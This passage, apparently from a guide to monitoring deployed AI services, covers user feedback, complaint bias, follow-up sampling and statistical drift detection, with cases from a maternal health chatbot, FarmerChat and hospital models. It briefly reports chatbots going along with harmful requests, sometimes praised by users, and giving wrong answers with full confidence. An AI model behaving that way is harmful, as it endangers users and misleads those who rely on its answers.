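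Complaints contain more detail than ratings, but some are unjustified. *WildReward* (2026) found users objecting after a model had correctly refused a sensitive request. In a maternal health service, a woman might complain that the chatbot would not name a drug, even though it was right to send her to a doctor. Such complaints are probably a small share of the total. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that refusals made up less than 3% of replies in two large collections of conversations and were about as common before negative feedback as elsewhere.

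Praise can be just as misleading. Liu and colleagues noticed that some users praised a model for going along with a harmful request, sometimes to encourage it to continue.

### Rephrased questions and corrections

People often show in their next message that an answer was poor. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sort feedback in users' messages into five types: rephrasing the question, pointing out an error and correcting it, pointing out an error without correcting it, asking for clarification, and praise. One of them read 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats with 25 models. Of the 223 left after filtering, 77 contained feedback. These 77 had 101 instances of it, including 37 rephrasings, 18 corrections and only nine cases of praise. Correcting a chatbot may get the user a better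 answer but thanking it won't, so a lack of thanks doesn't indicate that an answer failed.

Reading conversations by hand is slow, so the team used an LLM, Mixtral, to find the feedback. Mixtral marked 134 passages, of which 58 matched the human reader's. Its precision, the share of marked passages that were right, was 43%, and its recall, the share of real cases it found, was about 58%. The team then applied the method to the whole collection and extracted 173,859 examples. If precision was the same there, roughly 100,000 of them would not count as feedback by the human reader's standard, although the team considers many of Mixtral's false positives debatable.

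Liu and colleagues set a harder test by labelling every user message after the first in 109 conversations. The conversations came from LMSYS-Chat-1M and from WildChat, a collection of chats that people shared in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. With a better prompt, GPT-4o-mini reached a precision of 61% but a recall of 36%, so it missed almost two-thirds of the feedback.

Researchers disagree on how common feedback is. Liu and colleagues read the second user message in 34 WildChat conversations and found feedback in 30 of them. *WildReward*, which drew 10,000 follow-up messages from the same collection, classed about 82% as neutral and 17% as negative. The difference is too large to be due to chance. Liu and colleagues count a request such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as a sign that the first answer fell short, while *WildReward* looks for feedback that users state openly.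 Two services that report the share of messages with negative feedback may therefore be measuring different things.

These labels all come from outsiders, who have to guess what the user felt. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used 107 English conversations in which users themselves had marked the ChatGPT replies that dissatisfied them. About 17.8% of the 824 user messages followed such a reply. The researchers scored each detector by its average precision across all levels of strictness, and random guessing would score 17.8%. The best detectors scored about 33%, and GPT-5.1 scored about 26% when it saw only the user's message. One dissatisfied user had asked for an Instagram bio and then typed only "SHORTER", which is hard to recognize as a complaint without comparing it with the previous message. But when GPT-5.1 also saw the preceding reply, its score fell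 to about 20%, apparently because it mistook harmless changes of subject for dissatisfaction.

The usefulness of extracted feedback is also disputed. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had criticised, with and without seeing the criticism, and trained smaller models on the rewrites. Models trained on the rewrites informed by criticism did better than the others in three of four comparisons on a benchmark of short questions, but worse in all four on a benchmark of longer, harder questions.

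Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) reply in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the feedback is sound and the automated judges are at fault. They planted errors in good answers, such as deleting a vital detail, and asked two models to repair them. Feedback raised the larger model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the smaller one's from 43% to 78%. In a test with 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations, the rates rose from 70% to 89% and from 26% to 53%. The researchers then asked an LLM judge to choose between the revisions made with and without feedback, using the real cases in which only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem. The judge chose the repaired answer in only 34% of the larger model's cases and 54% of the smaller one's.

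The results on planted errors are more convincing than those on real conversations. Human reviewers mostly agreed with the LLM's judgments of whether a planted error had been fixed (kappa 0.81), but agreed only weakly with its judgments on real conversations (0.24). The check on real conversations also measured whether a revision had dealt with the user's criticism, though only one of the two revisions had been written to address it. Still, an operator who uses an LLM to sort complaints should have a person read a sample of those it dismisses, because the user may have spotted an error that the LLM cannot detect.

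The users in these collections chose to try a general chatbot, and many were testing it. None of the collections comes from a health or farming service. Error rates could be much higher for messages in mixed Hindi and English, or for voice notes from farmers.

### Abandonment and requests for a person

Many users who get a bad answer give no sign of it. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used an LLM to examine 100,000 English conversations from WildChat. The LLM found failures in 62,557 of them, and in 79% of those the user gave no open sign of a problem. In the most common pattern, which they call the walkaway, the user leaves abruptly without explanation. In another, the confidence trap, the model gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it.

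The 79% figure should be read with care because 63% of the conversations had only one user message, so the user had no later turn in which to object. Among longer conversations, the share of invisible failures was 50%. An LLM also labeled the failures, so some of the users who left may have got what they wanted. Potts and Sudhof had newer models answer 2,000 of the old questions and found fewer failures, most of them still invisible. But no users saw the new answers, so the test cannot show whether people today would object to them.

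Designers of automated monitoring have to decide how much each signal counts. *TRACE* (2026), which describes a method for tracing an AI agent's failures to their causes, gives explicit signals a weight of 1.0 and implicit ones a weight of 0.8 or 0.5. It multiplies each weight by the detector's confidence and takes the highest result as the session's score. A session goes forward for analysis if it scores at least 0.7 or contains any explicit signal. Because the method takes the highest result instead of adding them up, a session whose only signals have a weight of 0.5 can never reach 0.7, however many there are. A user who shows mild frustration throughout a long conversation could therefore go unnoticed. *TRACE* also treats abrupt abandonment as an explicit signal, like a thumbs-down. That might suit an office tool, but in a service where many satisfied users ask one question and leave,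 it could overwhelm reviewers with false alarms.

A user's request to speak to a person is easier to interpret than silence. IFRC's *Chatbots in Humanitarian Contexts* (2023), based on interviews with 11 practitioners and a short survey, reports that people who contact aid organisations often expect to reach someone who can handle a complex problem. Many write statements instead of questions, which simpler chatbots cannot interpret. A rise in requests for staff might mean that the chatbot has become worse or that people's problems have become harder. If there are few requests, the option may only be hard to find, so the operator should make it prominent before drawing conclusions from the number.

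### Who speaks up

Experienced users object far more often than novices. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used an LLM to rate how skilfully people used ChatGPT in about 21,000 conversations. It found failures in 64% of conversations with the most fluent users and in 24% of those with the least fluent, who set much easier tasks. But 59% of the fluent users' failures were visible, compared with 12% of the novices', which makes about 38 visible failures per 100 conversations for fluent users and three for novices. A team that counted complaints would think fluent users met failures 13 times as often as novices, when the real ratio was less than three.

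The method accounts for part of this gap, because the LLM counted questioning the chatbot's answers as a sign of fluency. Fluency also doesn't show whether someone is vulnerable, since a skilled user can be in danger and a novice may only want a recipe. But where less fluent users are also more vulnerable, as might be true among people new to both smartphones and formal health care, a count of complaints will give too much weight to those who need the least help.

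Suppose a service has 10,000 users, 5% of whom are vulnerable. 20% of the vulnerable users and 2% of the others get bad answers. Only 1% of the vulnerable users leave a rating, compared with 5% of the others. Assume, generously, that everyone who leaves a rating can tell a bad answer from a good one.

| | Vulnerable users | Other users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| Users given a bad answer | 100 | 190 | 290 (2.9%) |
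| Users who leave a rating | 5 | 475 | 480 |
| Expected ratings of bad answers | 1 | 9.5 | 10.5 (2.2%) |

The ratings suggest that 2.2% of users get bad answers, when the true figure is 2.9%. Statisticians correct this kind of error by reweighting, which means counting each group according to its share of all users instead of its share of the ratings. Here each vulnerable rater stands for 100 people and each of the others for 20:

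0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.9%

The average is now right only in expectation, because the figure for vulnerable users depends on five ratings. There is a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that none of the five users received a bad answer, in which case the service would record an error rate of zero for the users most at risk. If exactly one of the five did, the 95% confidence interval for the group's true rate runs from 0.5% to 72%, which is too wide to guide any decision.

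Reweighting also works only if, within each group, people who rate are typical of those who don't. Suppose vulnerable users who get a bad answer are half as likely to leave a rating as those who get a good one. Bad ratings would then make up 11% of the group's total instead of 20%, and the reweighted average would settle at about 2.5%, no matter how many ratings came in. If some of those users also gave a bad answer a thumbs-up, the estimate would fall further. The operator also has to know which users are vulnerable, which a sign-up form cannot reliably establish.

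### FarmerChat's reach and engagement

FarmerChat lets smallholder farmers ask about crops, livestock, pests and the weather by text, voice or photograph. The Center for Global Development reports 16 million interactions with 1.6 million farmers, or about ten per farmer. A speaker's profile in the ICT4D Conference's *AI-Enabled Advisory at Scale* says the service had reached more than 200,000 farmers in Kenya as of March 2026. 60 Decibels, a company that surveys customers by phone, reports nearly 600,000 users in 120 countries in *Smallholder farmers are following AI recommendations*. These totals presumably cover different things at different times, and none shows how many farmers still use the service.

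Engagement figures, such as the longer sessions of farmers who open the app's visual stories, are also ambiguous. According to CGAP, a partnership that promotes financial services for poor people, women in Kenya, India and Nigeria send 11.41 messages on average and men send 9.75. Women may find the service more useful, or they may need more attempts to get a usable answer. Digital Green could find out by reading a sample of long sessions and counting how many messages contain new questions and how many repeat earlier ones.

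Women make up 35% of users. Interviews suggested that women farmers were cautious because they had little trust in a sector dominated by men, a reason for staying away that usage logs could not have shown. Persuading a woman to install the app costs more than persuading a man. According to the Center for Global Development, a redesign that made the product seem more credible and relevant to women helped more than extra spending did.

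60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025) found that about seven in ten Kenyan users say they act on the advice. Researchers phoned 450 users chosen at random from a database that Digital Green supplied. Without seeing FarmerChat's replies, they also asked farmers what their last question was and what they had done about it, and later compared those actions with the replies. Two-thirds of the farmers described a definite action or decision, and 49% of those matched the advice completely or partly. Roughly a third of the farmers had therefore acted at least partly in line with the answer to their last question, so the evidence that farmers act on the advice is much weaker than the seven-in-ten figure suggests.

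The survey also shows how satisfaction scores can mislead. Nine in ten farmers reported no problems with the app, but 83% of the sample were using such a service for the first time, and these farmers were less likely to report problems. 60 Decibels suggests this is because the others could compare the app with an earlier product. Women were happier with the app than men, with a net promoter score of 75 compared with 57. This score is the percentage of people very likely to recommend a product minus the percentage unlikely to. Yet only 58% of women found the information easy to understand, compared with 66% of men.

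Reweighting the sample from 28% women to FarmerChat's overall 35% would raise the combined score by only about one point, and it would not correct the larger gap in education. About 51% of the respondents had been to university or a polytechnic and 1% had no schooling. 60 Decibels concludes that FarmerChat is not reaching the farmers with the lowest literacy.

### Reaching people who leave no feedback

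Calling a random sample of users lets the team choose whom it hears from. In the example with 10,000 users, estimating the rate of bad answers among the 500 vulnerable users to within five percentage points would take about 165 completed calls with them. If half the people called pick up, the team must try 330, and at 20 minutes each the completed calls take 55 hours. A random sample of 165 from all users would include only about eight vulnerable users, so the team has to sample that group separately. It also has to keep trying people who do not answer, since someone in hospital is harder to reach than someone who is well. Clinicians should judge from the logs whether an answer was bad, and callers should ask what the user did next before asking for an opinion.

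Interviews can help explain why farmers ignore advice, but a few dozen conversations cannot show how common a problem is. A farmer may have thought the advice was wrong, or may have had no money for fertiliser. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026), which draws on pilots in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar, concludes that advice services will need to be combined with others that ease such constraints. Jones-Garcia, Singaraju and colleagues, in *Rethinking digital inclusion*, want farmers to help shape the design and use of the tools as well as comment on them. That requires skilled interviewers who speak the local language.

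Voice channels can include people who read little or have no smartphone. In the Kenyan survey, 80% of farmers named text search among the most useful features and 19% named voice search, but half the sample had higher education, so these figures are a poor guide to what farmers without it need. Some respondents said they could not use the app when they ran out of mobile data. An automated phone line could take feedback without data or a smartphone. The operator would have to pay for the calls, and for people to transcribe and translate the recordings wherever speech recognition fails. CGAP reports that Digital Green works with partners to collect and label speech from diverse users so that its models recognise local terms.

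Community intermediaries can hear from people who would never call a stranger. Digital Green's earlier video programme relied on frontline workers to show films to groups of usually 10 to 30 farmers. *Diagnosing Data from ICTs to Provide Focused Assistance in Agricultural Adoptions* (2021) explains that the programme counted a practice as adopted only when someone had verified it. Verification is stronger evidence than a farmer's word over the phone, but it requires sending people to villages. Intermediaries also filter what reaches the operator. A farmer may not want to criticise the service to the person who introduced it, and a woman may not want to raise a private problem with a man from her village.

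Calls, interviews and meetings take time that people could spend earning. Cash or phone credit can bring in people who could not otherwise afford to take part, but it may also attract people who exaggerate how much they use the service. Some participants may fear losing the payment if their answers are critical, so the team should pay at the start and say that the amount does not depend on the answers.

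Frontline staff can report errors that users are unable to recognise. Fuletra and You describe Intelehealth, a non-profit that supports doctors who treat patients remotely. It uses the extent to which doctors edit or override the AI's suggestions as a practical signal of quality and safety. Recording these edits takes almost no extra work because doctors make them anyway, but a tired doctor may accept a bad suggestion, and an edit may reflect only a preference for different wording. When a chatbot answers patients directly, no doctor edits its answers, so staff have to read the transcripts. In IFRC's report, several aid workers say that chatbots can create "double work" for staff, such as checking conversations and following up with people. If an operator introduces a chatbot to save staff time, staff may have to use some of that time to find the people it has failed.

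## Detecting changes in data and accuracy

The log includes messages from users who never rate an answer or complain about one. A drift detector compares recent messages with earlier ones and raises an alarm when they differ by more than a set amount, so it can reveal a change that no user has reported. But a change in the messages does not always make the answers worse, and the answers can get worse while the messages stay the same. A team therefore also has to monitor accuracy, which is much harder to measure.

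### Setting up a detector

Suppose a charity runs a chatbot for pregnant women in Kenya, who write in Swahili, English or a mixture of the two. To detect changes in the women's messages, the team chooses a reference period, decides which features to track, compares them between periods, sets a threshold for an alarm and investigates each alarm.

The reference period should be one in which the team checked the answers and found them good. It should also fall in the same season as the current period, since a malaria peak changes what women ask about. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes the usual arrangement for a live system, in which the team keeps comparing a recent window of data with the reference. If the reference also moves forward each month, slow drift can go unnoticed. For example, if the share of mixed-language messages starts at 10% and rises by one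 percentage point a month, each month looks much like the one before, but the share reaches 25% after 15 months.

The team should track features whose change would lead it to act, such as language, message length, district or the share of replies that recommend a hospital. The number of messages is also worth tracking. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 of its own image-processing algorithms, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. The weekly count for two of them fell to zero because images had stopped reaching them, one after a type of scan was renamed in the records and the other after a change to the computer systems. Before the clinic counted runs systematically, it often learned of such faults from radiologists whose results were missing. A chatbot team could watch for a similar drop in messages from one telephone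 network.

### Comparing two periods

The population stability index (PSI) measures how far the shares of a set of categories have moved. If qᵢ is the share of category i in the reference period and pᵢ is its share now, then

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ), summed over all categories.

Suppose that the chatbot's messages move from 60% Swahili, 30% English and 10% mixed to 45%, 30% and 25%.

| Language | Reference share | Current share | Difference | ln(current / reference) | Contribution |
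|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 0.60 | 0.45 | −0.15 | −0.288 | 0.043 |
| English | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 0.10 | 0.25 | +0.15 | 0.916 | 0.137 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | | 0.18 |

The shares of Swahili and mixed messages both changed by 15 percentage points, but the mixed messages contribute three times as much because their initial share was small.

Banks use the index to check whether their current customers resemble the ones they used to build a credit model. By their usual rule, a PSI below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 means moderate change, and anything higher requires action. The language shift would count as moderate. These cut-offs are conventions, and others use different ones. Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)* puts the boundary for severe drift at 0.2, so its software would class a value of 0.22 as severe, while a bank would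 class it as moderate. Yurdakul (2018) points out in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* that people use the banking cut-offs without regard to how often they cause false alarms or miss real changes.

The meaning of a PSI value depends on the sample size. If nothing has changed, PSI · nm/(n + m), where n and m are the numbers of messages in the two periods, roughly follows a chi-square distribution. With three categories, this quantity exceeds 5.99 only 5% of the time. For 50 messages in each period, that threshold corresponds to a PSI of 0.24, so a value of 0.18 could easily be due to chance. For 10,000 messages in each, the threshold is 0.0012, so even a trivial move from 60/30/10 to 58/31/11, which has a PSI of 0.002, would be statistically significant. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues,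 2023) criticises both the rules of thumb, which are hard to justify statistically, and significance tests, which become doubtful in very large samples.

A threshold is more useful if it is based on how a shift would affect users. Suppose the chatbot gets 4% of Swahili and English messages wrong and 16% of mixed ones. The shift in language would then raise the overall error rate from 5.2% to 7%. The charity can decide whether that increase warrants an investigation, which it cannot do from the number 0.18.

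The choice of categories can matter more than the threshold. If the team's software labels mixed messages as Swahili, the shares are 70% and 30% in both periods and the PSI is zero. If a language was absent from the reference period, the formula divides by zero, so the team has to add a small artificial count or merge categories, and the PSI depends on which it does.

An alarm can also come from a change in how the team measures a feature. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a credit model that treats several recent enquiries as a sign of risk. When a new lender checks everyone's records for marketing, all customers look riskier, though none of them has changed. A chatbot team that installs new language-recognition software should also run it on the reference messages before comparing the periods.

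Message length has no natural categories, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test makes it unnecessary to invent any. For every possible length x, the team works out the share of messages that are no longer than x in each period, written F(x). The test uses the largest gap between the two:

D = the maximum over x of |F_reference(x) − F_current(x)|

If 40% of messages used to have ten words or fewer and 55% do now, D is at least 0.15. With 500 messages in each period, chance produces a D above about 0.09 only 5% of the time, so this would be good evidence of a change. With 100 in each, the threshold is about 0.19, so the evidence would be weak. The test is better at detecting shifts in the middle of the range than at the extremes. To detect changes in rare events, Dolin and colleagues recommend a related test, Anderson–Darling.

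Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can compare whole messages or images, once software has turned each into a list of numbers. If nothing has changed, two messages from different periods should be about as similar, on average, as two from the same period. MMD grows as messages from different periods become less alike than messages from the same period. To judge whether a difference is due to chance, the software repeatedly shuffles all the messages into two random groups and recalculates the MMD. If few shuffles produce a value as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. The result depends on how the software defines similarity, and it doesn't show what has changed.

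Small changes that persist are easier to detect by adding them up. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running total S of how far each new measurement x exceeds its normal level μ:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k), starting from S₀ = 0, with an alarm when Sₜ > h.

The allowance k absorbs ordinary variation. Because the total cannot fall below zero, a long run of good weeks does not delay a later alarm. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) describes earlier work that used CUSUM charts to monitor medical AI.

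Suppose nurses check 225 random replies a week and normally find errors in 10%. Chance alone gives the weekly figure a standard deviation of two percentage points. A common choice would be k = 1 point (half the standard deviation) and h = 8 points (four times the standard deviation). If the error rate rises to 13%, an average week adds 13 − 10 − 1 = 2 points, so the total passes h and triggers the alarm in about the fifth week. A chart that triggers an alarm only when a single week exceeds 16%, three standard deviations above normal, would take more than ten weeks on average. With these settings, CUSUM should raise a false alarm only about once in six years.

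### How averages hide harm

A running average is easy to read but can hide a trend. In 2024, a Mayo Clinic algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck failed in a growing share of cases each month, while the running average of its failure rate stayed below 5%. Staff took a median of 44 minutes to outline the arteries themselves, compared with 19 to correct the algorithm's outlines. They reported the failures one at a time, and every case seemed different. Cook and colleagues found the pattern only when they examined the year's failures together. Most came from new scanners, whose images were often too large for the algorithm. The clinic stopped sending it those images and began developing a replacement.

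Averages over users can hide a decline in a small group, as in the earlier example of the minority dialect, and they also make it far more expensive to detect. Suppose that a chatbot gets 10% of its answers wrong, and that the error rate then doubles to 20% for a group that sends 5% of the messages. The overall rate becomes

0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 20% = 10.5%.

A team can estimate how many labelled cases, meaning cases in which someone has established the right answer, it would need to detect such a change. For an increase from p₁ to p₂, the number required in each period is about

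n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the test's power, the chance of detecting a real change of this size, at 80%. The team needs about 57,700 labelled cases per period to detect the rise from 10% to 10.5% among all users, and about 200 to detect the rise from 10% to 20% within the group. If a nurse takes three minutes to judge each case, labelling takes nearly 2,900 hours for all users and ten hours for the group.

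The team must sample the group separately, as with follow-up calls, and must know which group to look at. Dolin and colleagues suggest searching the data for the subgroup, above a minimum size, whose accuracy has fallen most. The minimum prevents the search from picking out a handful of unlucky cases, but it also excludes the smallest groups. Collecting 200 cases from a refugee community that sends 20 messages a month would take ten months. Reading all 20 messages each month would reveal less about the error rate but might expose a dangerous answer in time to help someone.

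### False alarms

Searching many groups and features creates a new problem. If a team runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

If it runs them every week, it should expect about 52 false alarms a year. Staff who spend time investigating these will probably take the next alarm less seriously. In practice the tests are rarely independent. Language and district tend to change together, which makes a week with any false alarms less likely. But when a false alarm occurs, several tests may raise it at once and appear to confirm each other.

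The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each of the 20 tests then has a limit of 0.25%, and the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%. However, this makes each test less sensitive. To keep 80% power for the group whose errors doubled, the team would need about 370 labelled cases instead of 200, so more women could receive bad answers before anyone noticed. Dolin and colleagues point to newer methods that limit the share of alarms that are false and adjust as results come in, which lose less power when there are many tests.

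Another option is to repeat a test on fresh data before acting. At the 5% level, the chance of two false alarms in a row is 0.05² = 0.25%, the same as for each test under the Bonferroni correction with 20 tests. The team saves effort by collecting a second sample only after an alarm, but it waits longer to act and misses more real changes, since a test with 80% power detects a change twice in a row only 64% of the time. These drawbacks may be acceptable for a shift in message length. For a fall in the share of emergencies that the chatbot sends to hospital, a team should accept more false alarms and investigate after the first alarm.

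### Drift without a loss of accuracy

Medical imaging provides some of the best evidence that data can drift while measured accuracy stays the same. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group from 2016 to 2020. A model was used to detect 14 findings in the images. The researchers tracked its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random patient with a given finding higher than a random patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

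During the first wave of COVID-19, the AUROC hardly changed, though radiologists could see that the images were different. A detector that applied MMD to the images and the model's outputs flagged the start and end of the wave, with a delay. The stable AUROC does not prove that the model was still safe. It was calculated against labels that software had extracted from radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that drift can also affect such labels.

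The team then created artificial drift by adding patients of one type to the later sample. The detector flagged the change when added patients aged 18 to 35 made up 5% of the sample, but added patients over 65 had to make up 30%. The researchers could not explain the difference. With 4,000 images in each period, the detector flagged added male patients once they made up 40% of the sample, but with 500 images it never did. A small clinic might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays. A detector that works well on average can therefore be slow to flag changes in small services or among older patients.

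Drift detection is also useful when a team already checks accuracy by hand, because the sample it checks can go out of date. Suppose a hospital team reviews a model's results for 90 men and 10 women each month, to match the hospital's patients, and the model makes errors for 8% of men and 20% of women. The team finds an error rate of 9.2%. If women later make up 90% of patients, the true error rate will be 18.8%, but the team will still find 9.2% if it keeps reviewing 90 men and 10 women.

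Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, separate three questions that can be confused when interpreting a drift alarm: whether something has changed, whether the change affects the model's output, and whether the output is worse. They altered the numbers that two chest X-ray models use internally to represent an image, without changing the models' outputs. A detector that monitored a compressed version of these numbers raised an alarm in all six tests, while one that monitored outputs raised none. When the researchers altered the images themselves, for example with blur or noise, the first detector raised an alarm in 97% of tests and the second in 52%.

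In this study, "harm" means a worse score on a test, not an injury to a patient. The average shift in the models' predicted probabilities was the best guide to how much worse those probabilities became. Neither measure of the models' internal numbers did better than assuming an average amount of harm every time. But an internal measure was the best guide to how well the models still ranked patients, so no single signal was best for every kind of harm. Neither model had met the quality standard the researchers set in advance. The study is therefore strong evidence that drift alarms can be irrelevant, but weak evidence about which detector a hospital should buy.

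In real hospital records, whether a detector finds a shift also depends on where and when a team looks. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied a model that predicts deaths among patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their detector found no shift when they treated the pandemic as one long period, but it found one in April 2020 when they used a moving 14-day window. It found no shift when two hospitals adopted a more sensitive version of a blood test for heart damage. It did detect a change in how often one hospital ordered another heart test, and the model's AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system.

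Subasri and colleagues also report that, during the pandemic, a model retrained whenever the detector raised an alarm had an AUROC 0.44 higher than an unchanged model. Since AUROC cannot exceed 1, the unchanged model must have scored at most 0.56, which is little better than guessing. That would be a surprisingly large drop, so the figure needs independent confirmation before anyone relies on it.

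Conversely, concept drift can reduce accuracy without changing the inputs. If only the right answers have changed, comparing messages cannot detect the loss. A model can also lose one kind of accuracy while keeping another. Guan and colleagues cite a study of seven models that predicted kidney injury over nine years. The models continued to rank patients well, but their predicted risks drifted away from the actual rates. A hospital that tracked only AUROC, which measures ranking, would have missed this. The drift matters because a doctor who treats everyone with a predicted risk above 10% needs those predictions to be accurate.

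### The sepsis alert at the University of Michigan

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals use a model from the software company Epic to warn of it. In April 2020, the University of Michigan paused the model's alerts after nurses reported getting too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, confirm this and date the pause to between three and four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient.

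They also counted alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's. Between the third week before the first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of patients fell by 35%, partly because hospitals cancelled planned operations, and those who remained were sicker on average. But if the only change had been fewer patients without alerts, the share would have risen to just 14%. Total alerts also rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, so the nurses were right about the extra load.

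Wong and colleagues did not examine whether the model had become less accurate. More patients may really have been in danger, and even correct alerts can overwhelm a short-staffed ward. Later accounts often claim more than the alert counts establish. For example, *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* states that the system had to be deactivated because it could not adapt to changing patient demographics. The counts also do not show whether the pause helped patients, since some people with treatable sepsis may have gone without a warning.

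A chart of alert rates would probably have shown the problem before the pause. Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with alerts rose from 11% the week after the first case to 15% the following week. The chart would have given staff a reason to check a sample of alerts while there was still time to adjust the threshold, although it would not have shown whether Michigan should switch the alerts off.

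Epic has since updated the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. Many alerts were still false, and results varied greatly between institutions, so a hospital should test the model on its own patients before relying on the published figures.

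### Estimating accuracy without the right answers

The right answer may arrive long after the model's output, or not at all. A bank that defines default over 12 months has to wait a year to learn whether its predictions were correct, so it tracks its customers' characteristics in the meantime. A chatbot that advises a woman in early pregnancy may never receive a record of the birth.

A substitute label can shorten the wait. Dolin and colleagues mention billing codes, laboratory results and earlier outcomes, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90. But the link between the substitute and the real outcome can also drift. If a clinic runs short of beds, fewer women will be admitted, and a team that uses admission as its label for emergencies will conclude that emergencies have become rarer.

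When no new labels are available, a team can estimate the current error rate by weighting each language's old error rate by its current share of messages. The charity could use this method to estimate that the language shift would raise its error rate from 5.2% to 7%. The method works if the error rate within each language has not changed. If the new mixed-language messages come from a district with an unfamiliar dialect, the estimate will be too low.

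Other methods rely on the model's confidence. If a model has been right 90% of the time when it reported 90% confidence, its average confidence on new cases estimates its accuracy on them. This works only if the confidence stays calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities still match actual outcomes, which they did not in the kidney models. A team can also train a second model to predict where the first will be wrong. Badea and colleagues tried this, but their error model was weak, and they caution that their result is not a full test of the approach.

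All these estimates fail under concept drift. Suppose the health ministry lowers the blood-pressure limit for same-day care. The messages, the language mix and the model's confidence stay the same, and the old error rates reflect the old guideline. The estimate therefore stays at 5.2%, no matter how many women with readings between the two limits now receive the wrong advice. Only someone who applies the new guideline to recent cases can find these errors.

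Regular checks by people are therefore essential, especially where the system works alone. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) considers systems that would clear healthy-looking X-rays without a radiologist. Hospitals normally find errors when radiologists' readings disagree, but nobody would have read these images. The article suggests having radiologists read a random sample of them. Reports of harm would probably not be enough, it argues, because staff seldom file them about medical devices. Similarly, the charity could have nurses review a random sample of the conversations in which its chatbot recommended no care.

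### When an alert changes its own label

Even a complete record of outcomes can be misleading, because people act on the model's predictions. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* describes a hospital where nurses passed on about 55% of sepsis alerts to doctors. The patients in those cases were more likely to receive antibiotics in time, which may help explain a fall in deaths after the hospital introduced the model.

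Suppose a model flags 100 patients, of whom 30 would deteriorate without treatment. Staff treat them early and prevent 20 of the 30 cases. The records show that 10 of the 100 deteriorated, so the model appears to have been right 10% of the time instead of 30%, and this figure falls further as staff prevent more cases. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the model may rate such patients as low risk and stop flagging them.

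A reassuring score can distort the record in the other direction. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* warns of a theoretical risk that a model may rate a patient as low-risk because doctors have ordered few tests, and that the doctor may then delay testing because the score is low. If the diagnosis then never enters the record, the hospital will count a missed case as a correct prediction. A maternal chatbot could cause the same error by telling a woman to rest at home, where no one measures her blood pressure.

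If a team records which alerts staff saw and what they did next, it can avoid counting treated patients who did not deteriorate as never having been at risk. Comparing similar patients with and without treatment helps a little, but staff tend to treat those who look sickest, so the groups differ in ways the records may not capture. Withholding alerts at random would give a cleaner comparison, as shadow mode did at Penda Health, but it raises the same ethical problem. Reviewers can also judge whether an alert was reasonable given the information available at the time, regardless of the outcome.

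### The case for statistical tests

Dolin and colleagues report that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration have a plan for monitoring after release. They argue that this monitoring should be statistically valid, meaning that a team states its assumptions and knows how often its method will raise a false alarm or miss a real change. Occasional checks by clinicians don't come with known error rates, and patients may be harmed before clinicians notice a decline.

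In Dolin and colleagues' test for a loss of accuracy, a team first decides how large a drop τ it can tolerate. If M₀ is the performance before release and M₁ the performance now, the test starts from the assumption that M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ and raises an alarm only if the data contradict it. A separate test checks whether M₁ has fallen below a fixed minimum. Dolin and colleagues prefer this approach to models that keep retraining themselves on new data. Such models need a constant supply of correct answers, and their constant changes make it hard to work out which version made a particular error.

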